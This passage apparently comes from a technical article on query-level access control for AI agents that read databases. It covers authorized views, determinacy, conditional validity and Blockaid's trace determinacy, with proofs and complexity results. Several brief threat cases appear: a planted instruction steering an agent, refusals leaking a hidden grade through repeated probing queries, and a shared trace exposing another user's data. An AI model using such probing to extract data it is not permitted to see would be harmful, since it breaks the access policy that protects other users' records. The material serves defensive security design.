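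At this university that cannot happen, since students only have grades in courses they are registered for. A checker given this rule can apply it to the candidate's canonical database. Because Grades contains the row (Ana, c, g), the rule adds the row (Ana, c) to Registered. The missing atom can now map to that row, and the query passes. Database theorists use the term "chase" for this procedure of adding the rows that the rules require.

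Benedikt and colleagues give another example in which a rule of this kind determines whether a query can be answered. A view merges two tables, so a reader can't tell which table a pair of values came from. The query asks whether the first table contains a pair of two equal values. The view alone can't answer this, but the query becomes answerable if the database guarantees that every such pair in the second table is also in the first. Declaring such rules to the checker therefore lets an administrator prevent some refusals without widening the policy, provided that the database enforces them.

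### Proving that the views hide an answer

Suppose the agent asks for Ben's grade in databases:

Q(g) ← Grades(Ben, DB, g)

On this query's canonical database, V1 and V2 are both empty for Ana, so they give no conjunctive rewriting. But the recipe doesn't cover V3, which isn't conjunctive, so some calculation with the averages might still produce Ben's grade. To rule this out, the checker needs an argument that applies to every possible calculation.

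The concept of determinacy supplies one. A set of views determines a query if any two databases that agree on the views also agree on the query. A single pair of databases that agree on the views but not on the query is therefore enough to refute it. For Ben's grade, such a pair is easy to find. Take the actual database and swap Ben's and Cy's grades in the databases course:

| | Actual database | After the swap |
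|---|---|---|
| Ben's grade in DB | 70 | 80 |
| Cy's grade in DB | 80 | 70 |
| V1 | (Ana, DB, 90), (Ana, AI, 100) | the same |
| V2 | five registrations | the same |
| V3 | (DB, 80, 3), (AI, 80, 2) | the same |

V1 contains only Ana's own grades, and V2 doesn't use the Grades table. V3 stays the same because the three grades in the course still add up to 240. All three views are therefore the same in both situations, and any calculation that uses only the views gives the same result in both. It can't return 70 in one case and 80 in the other, so no rewriting exists in any language, and the checker must refuse the query.

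The query P, which lists Ana's classmates with all their courses, fails in the same way. If Ben drops OS, the row (Ben, OS) disappears from P's answer, but Ana's three views don't change, because she doesn't take OS and nobody has a grade in it.

Determinacy also makes the check a security guarantee. If the views determine a query, its answer contains nothing that Ana couldn't in principle have worked out from the views. Wang and colleagues call this criterion security, and here it is applied to answers that the system hasn't altered. The guarantee therefore extends from single queries to a whole session, however cunning the agent or the planted instruction that steers it. It protects only information that the views don't reveal, so it doesn't fix a carelessly written view that reveals too much.

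A checker needs a systematic way to find pairs like the grade swap. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when each view selects rows and columns from a single table and the query may join different tables but not a table with itself. The test considers every combination of rows that could produce a result. For each row in the combination, some view must show the row, and must show enough of it that replacing it with any other row that looks the same in that view would not change the result. The same researchers also built Blockaid, which checks a generalized form of determinacy.

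Suppose a view lists which students have a grade in which courses but omits the grades. The query "does Ben have a grade in databases?" passes this test, because any row that looks like Ben's in the view has the same student and course and so gives the same answer. The query for the grade itself fails, because (Ben, DB, 70) and (Ben, DB, 80) both appear in the view as (Ben, DB) but give different results.

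When the test fails, the proof by Zhang and colleagues constructs two databases that differ in a single row and give the same result for every view but different answers to the query. If V1 is Ana's only view and the query asks for Ben's grade, one database has no grades and the other has only Ben's. The researchers concede that the result is "still quite limited", because real views often contain joins. At the university, the result would cover V1 but not V2, which uses a join, or V3, which aggregates.

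### When a rewriting needs a richer language

If a query has a rewriting, the views determine the query. Two databases with the same view contents give the rewriting the same input, so its output is the same. A checker that accepts a query only after finding a rewriting therefore provides the full guarantee.

Conversely, if the views determine a query, then some function leads from the view contents to the answer, but a conjunctive query may not be able to express that function. Gogacz and Marcinkowski write that researchers took a surprisingly long time to understand this. Segoufin and Vianu seem to have been the first to notice that determinacy and rewriting might differ, and in 2005 they published a proof that the two coincide for conjunctive queries. Two years later, they and Nash discovered that the proof was wrong and found a counterexample.

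Nash and colleagues also describe a simpler counterexample by Foto Afrati. It concerns paths in a network, such as direct flights between airports. Let P3(x, y) mean that one can get from x to y in exactly three flights, and define P4 and P5 in the same way for four and five. All three are conjunctive queries over a table of flights. Someone who may see P3 and P4, but not the flights, can work out P5 with this formula:

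P5(x, y) holds if there is an airport z such that P4(x, z), and for every airport v with P3(v, z), also P4(v, y).

The formula finds every five-flight route. For a route x → a → b → c → d → y, let z be d. Four flights lead from x to d, and any airport that reaches d in three flights reaches y in four by adding the flight from d to y, so both conditions hold.

The formula also holds only when there is a route of five flights from x to y. If some z satisfies it, then P4(x, z) holds, so there is a route of four flights from x to z, whose first stop we call a. Three flights lead from a to z, so by the second condition four flights lead from a to y. Adding the flight from x to a gives a route of five flights from x to y.

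The formula uses "for every", so it is not a conjunctive query. P5 has no conjunctive rewriting, because the recipe for rewritings fails on it. The canonical database of P5 is the five-flight route from x to y through a, b, c and d. On it, P3 returns (x, c), (a, d) and (b, y), and P4 returns (x, d) and (a, y). If the checker joins these five rows and unfolds them, each one becomes a separate route with new intermediate stops. The routes that start at x end at c and d, and no flight leaves either airport. The unfolded candidate therefore doesn't guarantee a route from x to y of any length, including the five flights that P5 requires.

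In the flight example, adding a row to P3 can remove rows from the answer, because it adds another airport v that has to meet the condition. Nash and colleagues prove that, for conjunctive queries and views, this is the only obstacle to a conjunctive rewriting. If the views determine a query, and adding rows to the views never removes rows from its answer, then a conjunctive rewriting exists.

In the remaining cases the rewriting needs some form of negation. *On monotonic determinacy and rewritability for recursive queries and views* (Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues, 2020) lists the known results. If the definition of determinacy also covers infinite databases, every conjunctive query that conjunctive views determine has a rewriting in relational algebra, the set of operations on which SQL is based. Logicians often allow infinite databases because they make proofs easier, but views may determine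 a query over all finite databases without determining it over infinite ones. In the general case, according to the 2024 paper by Benedikt and colleagues, one can say almost nothing about how complicated a rewriting may have to be. No algorithm can decide in every case whether conjunctive views determine a conjunctive query.

The gap between the two notions probably matters less for access control than for theory. A checker that looks only for conjunctive rewritings refuses some safe queries, but it doesn't allow forbidden ones. Queries like P5 over views like P3 and P4 also look rare in ordinary business data. In practice, SQL itself creates a wider gap, because the Chandra–Merlin theorem doesn't cover aggregates, negation or duplicates.

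### The inference rules of Rizvi and colleagues

Rizvi and colleagues wanted a checker for SQL as people use it, so they didn't restrict themselves to conjunctive queries. They proposed a set of inference rules that start from the authorized views and derive further valid queries from them. For unconditional validity, the rules come down to three ideas:

- Each authorized view is valid once the user's name and any other parameters are filled in.
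- A query built entirely from valid queries is valid, and so is any query equivalent to it.
- If a valid query joins two tables, and the rules of the database guarantee that the join removes no rows from the first, then the part of the query that concerns the first table is valid by itself.

The first two ideas are enough for Ana's grades in her registered courses. V1 and V2 are valid, so their join is valid, and the model's query is equivalent to that join. As an example of the third, suppose the administrator had replaced V1 with a view that joins Grades with Registered before showing Ana her results. If the agent asks only for Ana's rows in Grades, its query has no join and doesn't match the view. But every grade belongs to a registered course, so the join removes nothing, and the rule allows the query by the same reasoning as in the chase. For SQL, the rule must also check that the join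 doesn't change the number of duplicates, unless the query removes duplicates.

To apply the rules, Rizvi and colleagues extended a query optimizer, the part of a database that looks for a fast way to run a query. An optimizer generates many equivalent forms of a query, and some optimizers can detect when a stored view would supply part of the result. The extended version also tracks which forms are valid. If it finds one valid form, it accepts the original query.

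Every rule derives valid queries from valid queries, so the check is sound. It isn't complete, because it can accept only queries that its rules and the optimizer's equivalences reach. An optimizer that can reorder joins but has no rule for removing a redundant one won't connect the three-way classmates query with V2, although a containment mapping does. It probably wouldn't find the formula for five flights either, and it can derive the university's overall average from V3 only if someone has given it a rule for combining averages. But one can add such a rule to an optimizer, whereas the Chandra–Merlin theorem doesn't apply to averages. A checker could combine the two methods by trying containment mappings on conjunctive queries and falling back on rules for the rest.

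Incomplete rules also make a refusal harder to interpret. If the checker tries every rule without finding a proof, the query may still be answerable from the views, and it may be worth the agent rewriting it in a simpler form. If the checker also finds two databases that agree on the views but disagree on the query, the query can't be answered from the views, and no rewording that keeps its meaning will help. The checker can report which kind of refusal it was without leaking anything, as long as it invents the values in the two databases instead of taking them from real records.

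Even a perfect test of unconditional validity would refuse some queries that Ana has every reason to consider harmless. Her agent might ask for the class list of the databases course:

Q(s) ← Registered(s, DB)

V2 shows Ana this list, but it would not if she weren't registered for the course. Unconditional validity requires the views to suffice on every database, so the checker must refuse her query. Zhang and Mendelzon call such a refusal "unnecessarily harsh". In their example, an employee is allowed to see colleagues' progress reports only for projects the employee works on. The employee asks who has reported progress on two particular projects. The checker must refuse even if the employee works on both.

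The agent can get around the problem by adding the condition that Ana takes the course:

Q(s) ← Registered(s, DB), Registered(Ana, DB)

This version passes because it can be rewritten as V2(s, DB), and today it returns the same three names. The alternative is to relax the test to conditional validity, which requires the views to be sufficient to answer the query only on databases that match the views' current contents.

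## Can the verdict depend on the data and on earlier answers?

Ana's agent wants the class list of the AI course and writes this query:

Q(s) ← Registered(s, AI)

V2 shows everyone in each course that Ana takes, and today it contains the rows (Ana, AI) and (Dee, AI). On every database that gives V2 these contents, the AI class list is Ana and Dee. V2 has no row for OS, so Ana can tell that she doesn't take that course, but not who does. A checker should therefore allow the query for the AI class list and refuse the same query for OS, although the two differ only in the name of the course.

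Rizvi and colleagues introduced conditional validity to draw this distinction. Let M be the current contents of the views. As Zhang and Mendelzon restate the definition, a query Q is conditionally valid if some query R over the views gives the same answer as Q on every database D with V(D) = M. This test permits any query that Ana could answer from the current contents of her views, including a query for Dee's grade in AI, which Ana can calculate from her own grade and the course average.

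### Writing the view contents into the query

Rizvi and colleagues gave inference rules for conditional validity in SQL, but the rules are incomplete. Zhang and Mendelzon found an exact test for conjunctive queries and views. It relies on conditional containment, where Q1 is conditionally contained in Q2 if Q2 returns every row that Q1 returns on every database that matches the current view contents. Queries over different tables can be conditionally equivalent, for instance when the view contents imply that both return no rows.

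The test adds what the views show to the query and then looks for a rewriting in the usual way. For the AI class list, it works like this:

1. For each row in a view, add the atoms that must hold for the row to be there. V2 contributes Registered(Ana, DB), Registered(Ben, DB), Registered(Cy, DB), Registered(Ana, AI) and Registered(Dee, AI).
2. Add the condition that the views contain no other rows. If Ana and a student s both take course c, then (s, c) must be one of V2's five rows.
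3. Use this condition to narrow down the variables. The query contains Registered(s, AI), and step 1 added Registered(Ana, AI), so (s, AI) must be a row of V2. That leaves only Ana and Dee as values of s, and the query splits into one that returns Ana and one that returns Dee.
4. Look for an ordinary rewriting of the result. V2(Ana, AI) and V2(Dee, AI) supply it, so the query passes.

After the first two steps, the query gives its original answer on every database that matches the views and an empty answer on all others. Databases that don't match can no longer violate a containment, so the conditional problem becomes an ordinary containment problem. Step 3 is needed because "no other rows" is a negation, which containment mappings can't handle. It replaces the negation with simple comparisons such as s = Dee or s ≠ Ana, though the number of separate queries can grow very large.

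For OS, the same steps show only that s is not Ana, since otherwise V2 would have a row for OS. A rewriting would need a view row that guarantees Registered(s, OS), but V2 has such rows only for courses that Ana takes. Zhang and Mendelzon prove that a query is conditionally valid exactly when the extended query has a rewriting, so a better search wouldn't find a rewriting for OS. Their theorem doesn't cover aggregates such as V3, but V3 has no row for OS either.

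The test also settles their earlier example of the employee who may see progress reports only for the employee's own projects. Call the employee 88 and the two projects in the query XP1 and XP2. The verdict depends on what the views show:

| Current view contents | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employee 99 has reported on XP1 and on XP2 | Allow | The two rows prove that 88 works on both projects, so the view holds all their reports |
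| Employee 99 has reported on XP2, and there is no report on XP1 | Refuse | 88 may not work on XP1, in which case the view would hide any reports on it |
| No reports, but a second view lists all assignments and shows 88 on both projects | Allow | The first view would show any report on these projects, so the answer must be empty |
| No reports and no second view | Refuse | The views don't show whether 88 works on either project |

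The base tables could be identical in the last two cases. Employee 88 may work on both projects each time, but only the second view shows this. A checker that looked up the assignments directly in the base table could allow the query in the last case too, and 88 would get the same empty list. But permission would then depend on a table that 88 has no view of. This would do little harm here, since employees presumably know their own projects, but with other data the same shortcut can reveal a secret.

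### Can a refusal give away hidden data?

Kanza and colleagues show how this happens with a test that looks reasonable. The system runs each query twice, once on the full data and once on a copy without the hidden parts, and allows the query if the two answers agree. Suppose the policy hides which student has which grade, and a user asks whether student 12345 has a grade of 0, then 1, and so on up to 100. For every wrong number, both answers are empty and the query passes. At 98, the student's actual grade, only the full data contain a match, so the system refuses the query and thereby reveals the grade.

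The same test would reveal Ben's 70 to Ana. An agent can send all 101 questions in a loop, though a person might tire of asking them.

Kanza and colleagues avoid the leak with a criterion called local validity, which requires the query to have the same answer on every version of the data that differs from the real data only in the hidden parts. In their example, the document contains the grades 78, 93 and 98, and the system now refuses the question for all three. The user can infer that student 12345 has one of these grades, but a permitted query that lists all grades without names reveals just as much. They also prove that the verdict is the same for any two documents that differ only in what the policy hides.

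For authorized views, the corresponding criterion is determinacy on the current data, which *Formal Foundations for Access and Inference Control in Databases* (Guarnieri, 2017) calls instance-based determinacy. The views V determine Q on the current database D if Q(D′) = Q(D) for every database D′ with V(D′) = V(D). Any conditionally valid query meets this criterion, because its rewriting R always gives the same answer for the same view contents.

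Guarnieri illustrates the idea with an "or", which also works in the university example. Suppose Ana asks, "Do I take AI, or does Ben take OS?" She takes AI, so the answer is yes whatever Ben takes, and the checker can allow the question. If she didn't take AI, the answer would depend on whether Ben takes OS, and the checker would have to refuse. The refusal would tell her only that she doesn't take AI, which she can see in V2.

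The verdict can't depend on hidden rows, even though the definition mentions the true answer Q(D). If two databases have the same view contents, then the same set of databases matches each of them. The verdict depends only on whether Q has the same answer throughout that set, so it is the same for both databases. Ana could in principle work out the verdict herself from the views. This is also true of an incomplete checker that refuses too much, as long as it decides using only the query, the policy and the view contents. Guarnieri applies the security criterion of Wang and colleagues to refusals too, so it also covers the symbol that the system returns in place of a withheld answer.

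### Relying on answers the agent already has

A checker for conditional validity has to read the views, which may be large. Blockaid, a checker that Zhang and colleagues built for web applications, makes no database reads of its own. It sits between the application and the database and records earlier queries and their answers in a trace. It uses the trace, the policy and the user's identity to decide whether to allow each new query.

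Their criterion is trace determinacy. Suppose the trace contains queries Q1 to Qn with answers O1 to On. A new query Q passes if Q(D1) = Q(D2) for every pair of databases D1 and D2 that obey the database's own rules and meet three conditions:

- V(D1) = V(D2) for every authorized view V.
- Qi(D1) = Oi for every earlier query Qi.
- Qi(D2) = Oi for every earlier query Qi.

This is ordinary determinacy when the trace is empty, and determinacy on the current data when the trace contains the full contents of every view. In between, each recorded answer rules out some databases, so a longer trace can make more queries permissible but never fewer.

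To get the AI class list from such a checker, Ana's agent sends two queries:

```sql
SELECT course
FROM Registered
WHERE student = 'Ana' AND course = 'AI';

SELECT student
FROM Registered
WHERE course = 'AI';
```

The query about Ana's own registration passes on any database, because V2 always contains the answer. It returns one row, so the checker then considers only databases on which Ana takes AI, and V2 determines the class list on all of them. If the agent sends the class-list query by itself, the checker refuses it even though Ana does take AI, because no answer in the trace rules out a database on which she doesn't. Determinacy on the current data would allow the class-list query without the earlier query.

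Existing software often fetches data before checking permission. Zhang and colleagues found that Spree, an online-shop program, fetched an order from the database and only then checked whether the user was allowed to view it. Blockaid can't control what an application does with a row, so it has to assume that the user will see everything the application fetches, and it refuses such queries. The researchers changed such code to fetch only data already known to be accessible. In Autolab, a course-management program, they split a single query for a course into several, which check step by step whether the course exists and whether it is disabled. Agents that tend to fetch data before checking permission would run into the same refusals.

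The checker could instead look up the missing fact itself. Zhang and colleagues note that these lookups would have to be answerable from the views, or else the checker's decision could leak information. With such lookups, determinacy on the current data becomes the right criterion. They rejected the idea partly because of the extra work, since the checker would have to find a small set of useful queries or fetch everything the user may see. They also argued that a well-written application should never send a query that is safe only because of what the database currently happens to contain, so refusing such a query exposes a bug.

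The argument about bugs is weaker for agents. An application has its own access checks, which Blockaid backs up, but an agent that writes new SQL may have none. Looking up Ana's registration in V2 would avoid a refusal and a retry. But a refusal that includes the missing fact ("first establish that Ana takes AI") achieves nearly the same with a simpler checker, and the system can produce it without reading the data.

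### What the test guarantees for a whole program

An agent's final reply depends on many queries and on everything the model does between them. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the test for single queries with the behaviour of the whole program. They model the program as a function P(u, r, D), which takes the user's identity u, a request r and the database D, and produces a response. The program satisfies noninterference, a standard notion in computer security, if its response depends on the database only through the views:

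If V(D1) = V(D2) for every view V of user u, then P(u, r, D1) = P(u, r, D2).

A checker enforces the policy correctly if every program satisfies noninterference when it runs behind the checker. The word "every" matters here, because it includes programs written to extract data. The theorem has two halves:

- **Sufficient:** if the checker allows only queries that pass trace determinacy, it enforces the policy correctly.
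- **Necessary:** if a checker decides from the user's identity, the query and the trace alone, and enforces the policy correctly, then every query it allows passes trace determinacy.

The proof of sufficiency compares two runs of the same program on databases with the same view contents. Both runs start in the same state, and steps that don't involve the database have the same effect in both. When the program sends a query, the two traces are identical, so the checker gives the same verdict. If it refuses, both runs stop with the same error. If it allows the query, trace determinacy guarantees the same answer, because both databases have the same view contents and are consistent with the trace. The runs therefore never diverge, and their responses are equal.

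Trace determinacy is necessary for a checker to allow a query safely. If the checker allows a query Q after some trace, a program can send the queries in the trace, ignore the answers, then send Q and return its result. Because the checker enforces the policy correctly, this program must return the same result on any two databases that agree on the views and produce that trace, which is exactly what trace determinacy requires of Q. So a checker with no other information can't safely allow more queries, although it may allow fewer.

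The theorem assumes that the application identifies the user correctly and passes the right identity to the checker. It also assumes that the program is deterministic, finishes and has no side effects, although Zhang and colleagues say that standard techniques can relax this. All sensitive data must reach the program through queries that the checker sees, and users must not exploit side channels such as response times. The policy covers only reading. The recorded answers must stay true until the trace ends.

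Zhang and colleagues had web applications in mind, so applying the theorem to agents is an inference. A language model's output is usually partly random, but one can treat the random choices as part of the request. For each fixed series of choices, the agent is deterministic and the proof holds. An agent also continues after a refusal, whereas the program in the theorem stops. This shouldn't matter as long as the refusal message contains nothing drawn from hidden data, because both runs then get the same refusal at the same point.

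Other tools can break the guarantee, because the theorem limits only what gets out through the checked database connection. If the agent also searches a shared drive that contains Ben's transcript, the two runs may differ even if the agent makes no forbidden query.

### Long sessions, stale answers and shared traces

Blockaid clears the trace at the end of each web request, usually after a second or so. An agent may work on one question for an hour, and a conversation can last for days. The sources covered here don't specify how much time an agent's trace should cover, but the definitions support some conclusions.

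Clearing the trace early is always safe. A shorter trace leaves more pairs of databases to consider, so it can cause refusals but can't let a forbidden query through. The agent may have to repeat some queries, though. For example, Ana's registration in AI may still be in the text that the model reads, but if the checker no longer has a record of it, the agent has to fetch it again. The trace must come from the checker's own records, not from the agent's account of what it has seen. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent report a false fact, and the checker could allow a query that it should refuse.

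Keeping the trace too long is dangerous because the data can change. Suppose the agent fetches Ana's registration in the AI course in the morning. At noon Ana drops the course, and at one o'clock another student, Eve, joins it. If the agent asks for the class list at two, the morning's answer is still in the trace, so the checker allows the query. The database runs it on the current data and returns Dee and Eve. Ana's view no longer shows either of them, and it never showed Eve.

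Contradictory answers are worse, because they make every query pass the check. Suppose a lecturer corrects Ana's grade in the databases course from 90 to 95, and the agent reads it before and after the correction. A student has at most one grade per course, so no database is consistent with both answers. Trace determinacy is a condition on every pair of databases that fits the trace. Here no such pair exists, so every query meets the condition, even one for all the grades at the university. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that answers don't change during a request. A checker for agents can't rely on that assumption over a long session, so it should test whether the recorded answers can all be true at once, and start a new trace if they can't.

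There are several ways to deal with stale answers:

- The database can run the whole session on a snapshot, a frozen copy of the data as they were at the start. The trace then stays true, but Ana keeps her old access and sees old data until the session ends.
- The checker can rerun the earlier queries that a verdict relies on, together with the new query, on one short-lived snapshot. This keeps permissions up to date at the price of extra queries.
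- The agent can put the condition that Ana takes AI into the query itself, as with the class list for databases. The database then checks her registration at the moment the query runs.

Putting the condition into the query looks like the best habit for an agent because it needs no trace. Kanza and colleagues similarly note that if a query is valid for every document with a given structure, the system doesn't have to check it again after an update. But the agent has to know which condition to add, and some permissible queries become long and awkward. For those queries, a trace limited to one task and one snapshot seems a sensible default.

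Larger systems often divide a task among several agents. If all of them work for Ana, they can share a trace, because together they act as one program for one user. Separate traces are also safe but cause more refusals. For example, one agent may have established that Ana takes AI, but the checker refuses another agent's query for the class list because that agent's own trace doesn't show that she takes the course.

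Agents that work for different users must not share a trace. Suppose Ben's agent fetches his grade in the databases course, which his V1 permits, and the answer, 70, goes into a trace that Ana's agent also uses. When Ana's agent asks for Ben's grade, the checker considers only databases that are consistent with the trace. Ben's grade is 70 in all of them, so the query passes and Ana sees his grade. The definition of trace determinacy assumes a single user, and the theorem does not cover a mixed trace. An assistant that serves Ben and then Ana therefore needs a new trace when the user changes. It also needs its memory cleared, because a model that still has Ben's grade in its context can repeat it to Ana without sending a query.

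## How hard is the decision to compute?

The tests described so far need very different amounts of computation. Comparing two short conjunctive queries is usually quick, but no program can decide in every case whether a set of views determines a query.

Theorists classify a problem by how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. They consider a problem manageable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, which they call polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. For coNP-complete problems, every "no" has a short proof instead. At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a "yes" means that each of possibly exponentially many cases has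 a short proof. A problem is undecidable if no program stops with the right answer on every input, however much time it has.

Except for undecidability, these grades matter only if finding a short proof is harder than checking one. Whether it is harder is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, according to Maier (2026) in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. In October, OpenAI had released 722 AI-written manuscripts that settled several famous problems in theoretical computer science, but the theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that none of them brings P versus NP closer to an answer.

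| Problem | What counts as input | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Containment of conjunctive queries | Both queries | NP-complete |
| The same with inequalities such as x ≠ y | Both queries | Complete for the second level |
| Conditional containment | Both queries and the view contents | Complete for the second level |
| Conditional emptiness: do the view contents imply that a query returns nothing? | The query, the views and their contents | coNP-complete |
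| Existence of a conjunctive rewriting | The query and the views | NP-complete; n view atoms are enough for a query with n atoms |
| Monotonic determinacy, for conjunctive queries and views | The query and the views | In NP |
| Determinacy, for conjunctive queries and views | The query and the views | Undecidable |
| Containment or determinacy with unrestricted negation | The queries and any views | Undecidable |

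Monotonic determinacy is determinacy with the extra condition that adding rows to the views never removes rows from the query's answer. For conjunctive queries and views, a conjunctive rewriting exists exactly when monotonic determinacy holds.

### Timetables in disguise

Containment of conjunctive queries is NP-complete because other hard problems can be translated into it. Suppose the university has three exam slots and wants no student to have two exams in the same slot. Ana takes DB and AI, so those two courses clash, and so do DB and OS, because of Ben. Two yes-or-no queries over a table Link express the problem:

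T() ← Link(p, q), Link(q, p), Link(p, r), Link(r, p), Link(q, r), Link(r, q)

G() ← Link(db, ai), Link(db, os)

The variables of T stand for the three slots, and T links every slot to the other two. The variables of G stand for the courses, and G links the courses that clash. T is contained in G exactly when there is a containment mapping from G to T. This mapping assigns each course a slot, and because T never links a slot to itself, clashing courses get different slots. Here db can go to p, and ai and os can both go to q.

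Three courses are easy to schedule, but the same translation works for three hundred. The general problem is colouring a graph with three colours, which is NP-complete. A program that decided containment quickly for all queries would therefore also schedule any set of exams quickly.

The difficulty comes from using one table many times. Each atom of G could map to any of the six atoms of T. If the query being mapped to uses each table only once, each atom of the other query has at most one possible target, and the search is trivial. Class lists and similar queries join a table with itself, but usually only two or three times.

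### When one mapping is not enough

Inequalities make containment harder because a single mapping may no longer cover every database. Take a table of flights that includes sightseeing flights, which land where they took off:

A() ← Flight(x, y), Flight(y, z), x ≠ z

B() ← Flight(u, v), u ≠ v

Query A asks whether some trip of two flights, from x to y and then from y to z, ends at a different airport from where it began. Query B asks whether some flight connects two different airports. A is contained in B, because if both flights landed where they took off, the trip would end where it began. But which flight satisfies B depends on the database. B's atom can map to the first flight if x and y differ, but has to map to the second if they are the same airport. A checker needs a mapping for each such case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

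Conditional containment has the same "for every case, some mapping" form, because writing the view contents into a query splits it into many queries. Zhang and Mendelzon measured how the difficulty grows with the size of the queries and the view contents. They held the view definitions fixed because administrators change them much less often than users change their queries. Counting the view contents as input matters in practice because a query may have five atoms while a registrar's views may have a hundred thousand rows. If a condition offers a choice among 1,000 view rows in three separate places, there are a billion combinations, even if most contradict the query.

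Zhang and Mendelzon proved that conditional emptiness is hard by adapting a result by Serge Abiteboul and Oliver Duschka. That result shows that deciding whether any database could have produced the given view contents is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A checker that guards against stale answers by testing whether its trace is consistent faces a similar problem, though many contradictions, such as two different grades for Ana in one course, are easy to spot.

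### How long a rewriting can be

If a query with n atoms has any conjunctive rewriting, it has one with at most n view atoms, so a search for a rewriting can stop at that size. Alon Levy and colleagues found this bound for ordinary rewritings, and Zhang and Mendelzon show that it also holds for conditional ones.

Suppose Q has n atoms and R is an ordinary rewriting of Q with a hundred view atoms. Since the unfolded R is contained in Q, there is a mapping from Q to the unfolded R. This mapping sends each atom of Q into the definition of one view atom, so it uses at most n view atoms. If we delete the others, the mapping still works, so the shortened rewriting is still contained in Q. Deleting conditions can only add rows to the answer, so the shortened rewriting also returns everything Q returns and is therefore equivalent to Q.

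A rewriting this short, together with its mappings, is a short proof that a rewriting exists, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because it includes testing whether two yes-or-no queries are equivalent, which is already NP-complete. When the only view is a yes-or-no query, another yes-or-no query has a rewriting exactly when it is equivalent to the view.

Benedikt and colleagues show that some combinations of fairly simple rules about the data make monotonic determinacy undecidable, even for conjunctive queries and views. It stays decidable if each rule starts from a single atom. They compare such rules to the references between tables that SQL databases enforce. The university's rule that every grade belongs to a registered course is of this kind, so an administrator can declare it without making the problem undecidable.

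### Why no program can decide determinacy

Determinacy for conjunctive queries was an open problem for thirty years. In 2015 Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved it undecidable when databases may be infinite, and in 2016 they proved the same for finite databases.

Determinacy compares two databases, and the proof begins by merging them into one, with the rows of one coloured green and those of the other red. If both databases give a view the same contents, then wherever the view's pattern occurs in green, it must also occur in red with the same visible values, and vice versa, though the hidden values may differ. To test a query, one starts with a green copy of its canonical database and keeps adding the rows that these rules require. This is a chase, like the one that added Ana's missing registration. The views determine the query exactly when a red copy of the query eventually appears with the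 same answer.

Suppose the only view lists who has a grade in which course, and the query looks up Ben's grade in the databases course (DB). The chase starts with a green row (Ben, DB, g). The view contains (Ben, DB), so there must be a red row (Ben, DB, h), where h is a new, unknown grade. The green row already matches the red row on the columns in the view, so the chase stops. The red grade is h, not g, so the view doesn't determine Ben's grade, and the green and red rows are the two databases that prove it.

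With views that contain joins, the chase may never stop, because each new red row can require new green rows. Gogacz and Marcinkowski use this to encode a word puzzle. The puzzle gives pairs of letter strings that can be swapped for each other anywhere in a word, and the task is to determine whether such swaps can turn one given word into another. Logicians have long known that no program can solve all such puzzles. Many-legged patterns of coloured rows, called "spiders", represent the letters, and the views represent the permitted swaps. A program that decided determinacy for views with joins could therefore solve all the puzzles, so no such program can exist.

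The problem remains decidable in restricted cases. Gogacz and Marcinkowski list views with a single output column and views that follow paths through a network, such as the routes of three and four flights.

They also remark that the problem becomes decidable if the current contents of the views are part of the input. If we leave aside the database's own rules, this is because any counterexample can be reduced to a limited size. Suppose two databases both produce the current view contents, but some row is in the query's answer on only one of them. In each database, we can keep just the rows needed to produce the view contents, plus, in the database that gives the extra answer, the rows that produce it. Deleting rows never adds anything to the result of a conjunctive query, so the smaller databases still match the views and still disagree on the query. For Ana's V1 and V2, each needs at most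 12 rows, plus one for each atom of the query. A program can try all databases up to that size, counting those that differ only in the names of unknown values as the same.

The problem is decidable if the checker reads the view contents, but these may be huge. Using a trace instead makes the input smaller but the problem undecidable, because ordinary determinacy, which is undecidable, is the special case of trace determinacy where the trace is empty.

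### What SQL adds

All the decidable cases above concern queries that return sets of rows. SQL keeps duplicates by default, so two queries are fully equivalent only if they return each row the same number of times.

Containment now means that one query never returns more copies of a row than the other. Nobody knows whether a program can decide this for conjunctive queries. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) traces the problem to a 1993 paper. Counting copies leads to inequalities between polynomials in whole numbers, which are undecidable in general. Konstantinidis and colleagues extend the range of decidable cases, but their method can take doubly exponential time. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) still described the general problem as open in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection*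 (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from that month's release, and none is about query containment. *Time to Move on* (2026) predicts that any algorithm for the general problem would be completely impractical.

A checker that tests a rewriting needs to decide equivalence, which is much easier than containment when duplicates count. If the base tables contain no duplicates, two conjunctive queries return the same rows the same number of times exactly when they have the same atoms after variables are renamed and repeated atoms removed. Badia and colleagues report that testing this is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. Equivalence stays decidable with union or inequalities, although either one makes containment with duplicates undecidable.

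The classmates query without `DISTINCT`, which returned 13 rows, shows how this helps. The checker can use V2 twice:

R(s, c) ← V2(x, c), V2(s, c)

This rewriting returns 3 × 3 rows for databases and 2 × 2 for AI, 13 in total. When unfolded, it contains the three atoms of the model's query, with Registered(Ana, c) repeated. The checker can therefore allow the query with its duplicates.

A comparison with NULL is neither true nor false, even if both sides are NULL. Joining Grades with itself on all three columns therefore drops any row with a missing grade, but a containment mapping would wrongly treat the join as redundant. *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) cites NULLs and empty results among the reasons why database administrators can't realistically verify by hand that two queries are equivalent.

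Negation makes containment harder to decide. If a query may negate single atoms, as in "students registered for a course without a grade in it", containment under set semantics moves up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as long as tables have a limited number of columns. Without that limit, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Full relational algebra allows negation anywhere, and containment becomes undecidable. If it were decidable, one could test whether a query can ever return a row by checking whether it is contained in a query that is always empty. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do this for all queries on finite databases.

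Aggregates raise the same difficulty as duplicates. A `COUNT(*)` over a join returns the number of rows the join would produce, so comparing two counts is the same problem.

### Living with the worst case

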